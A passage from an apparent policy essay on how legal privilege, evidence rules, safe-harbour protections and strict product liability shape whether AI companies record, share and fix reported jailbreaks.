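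The record helps a company in court only if the company behaved well. If it shows that Alder left the jailbreak open because a stricter classifier would annoy paying customers, Alder would be better off without it, which gives everyone else a good reason to want it. Sending every report through lawyers would slow down the repair and wouldn't hide what happened, because in the United States legal privilege protects communications made to get legal advice but not the underlying facts. Fear of liability shouldn't stop a company from making a repair either, because US federal courts generally don't admit a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

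Lawmakers could change the incentive more directly by giving companies some legal protection when they share information. The Frontier Model Forum asks for clearer protection, warning that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties or lawsuits. A narrow rule could stop plaintiffs from using the mere fact that a company ran a reporting programme or passed on a warning, while still letting them use evidence that it failed to act. Blanket immunity would go too far because it would also cover a developer that shared a jailbreak and then did nothing about it.

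Strict liability would go further, because it makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. What the company knew then matters much less, so it gains little from avoiding reports and a lot from fixing faults early. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Courts have not yet decided whether a jailbroken model counts as defective.
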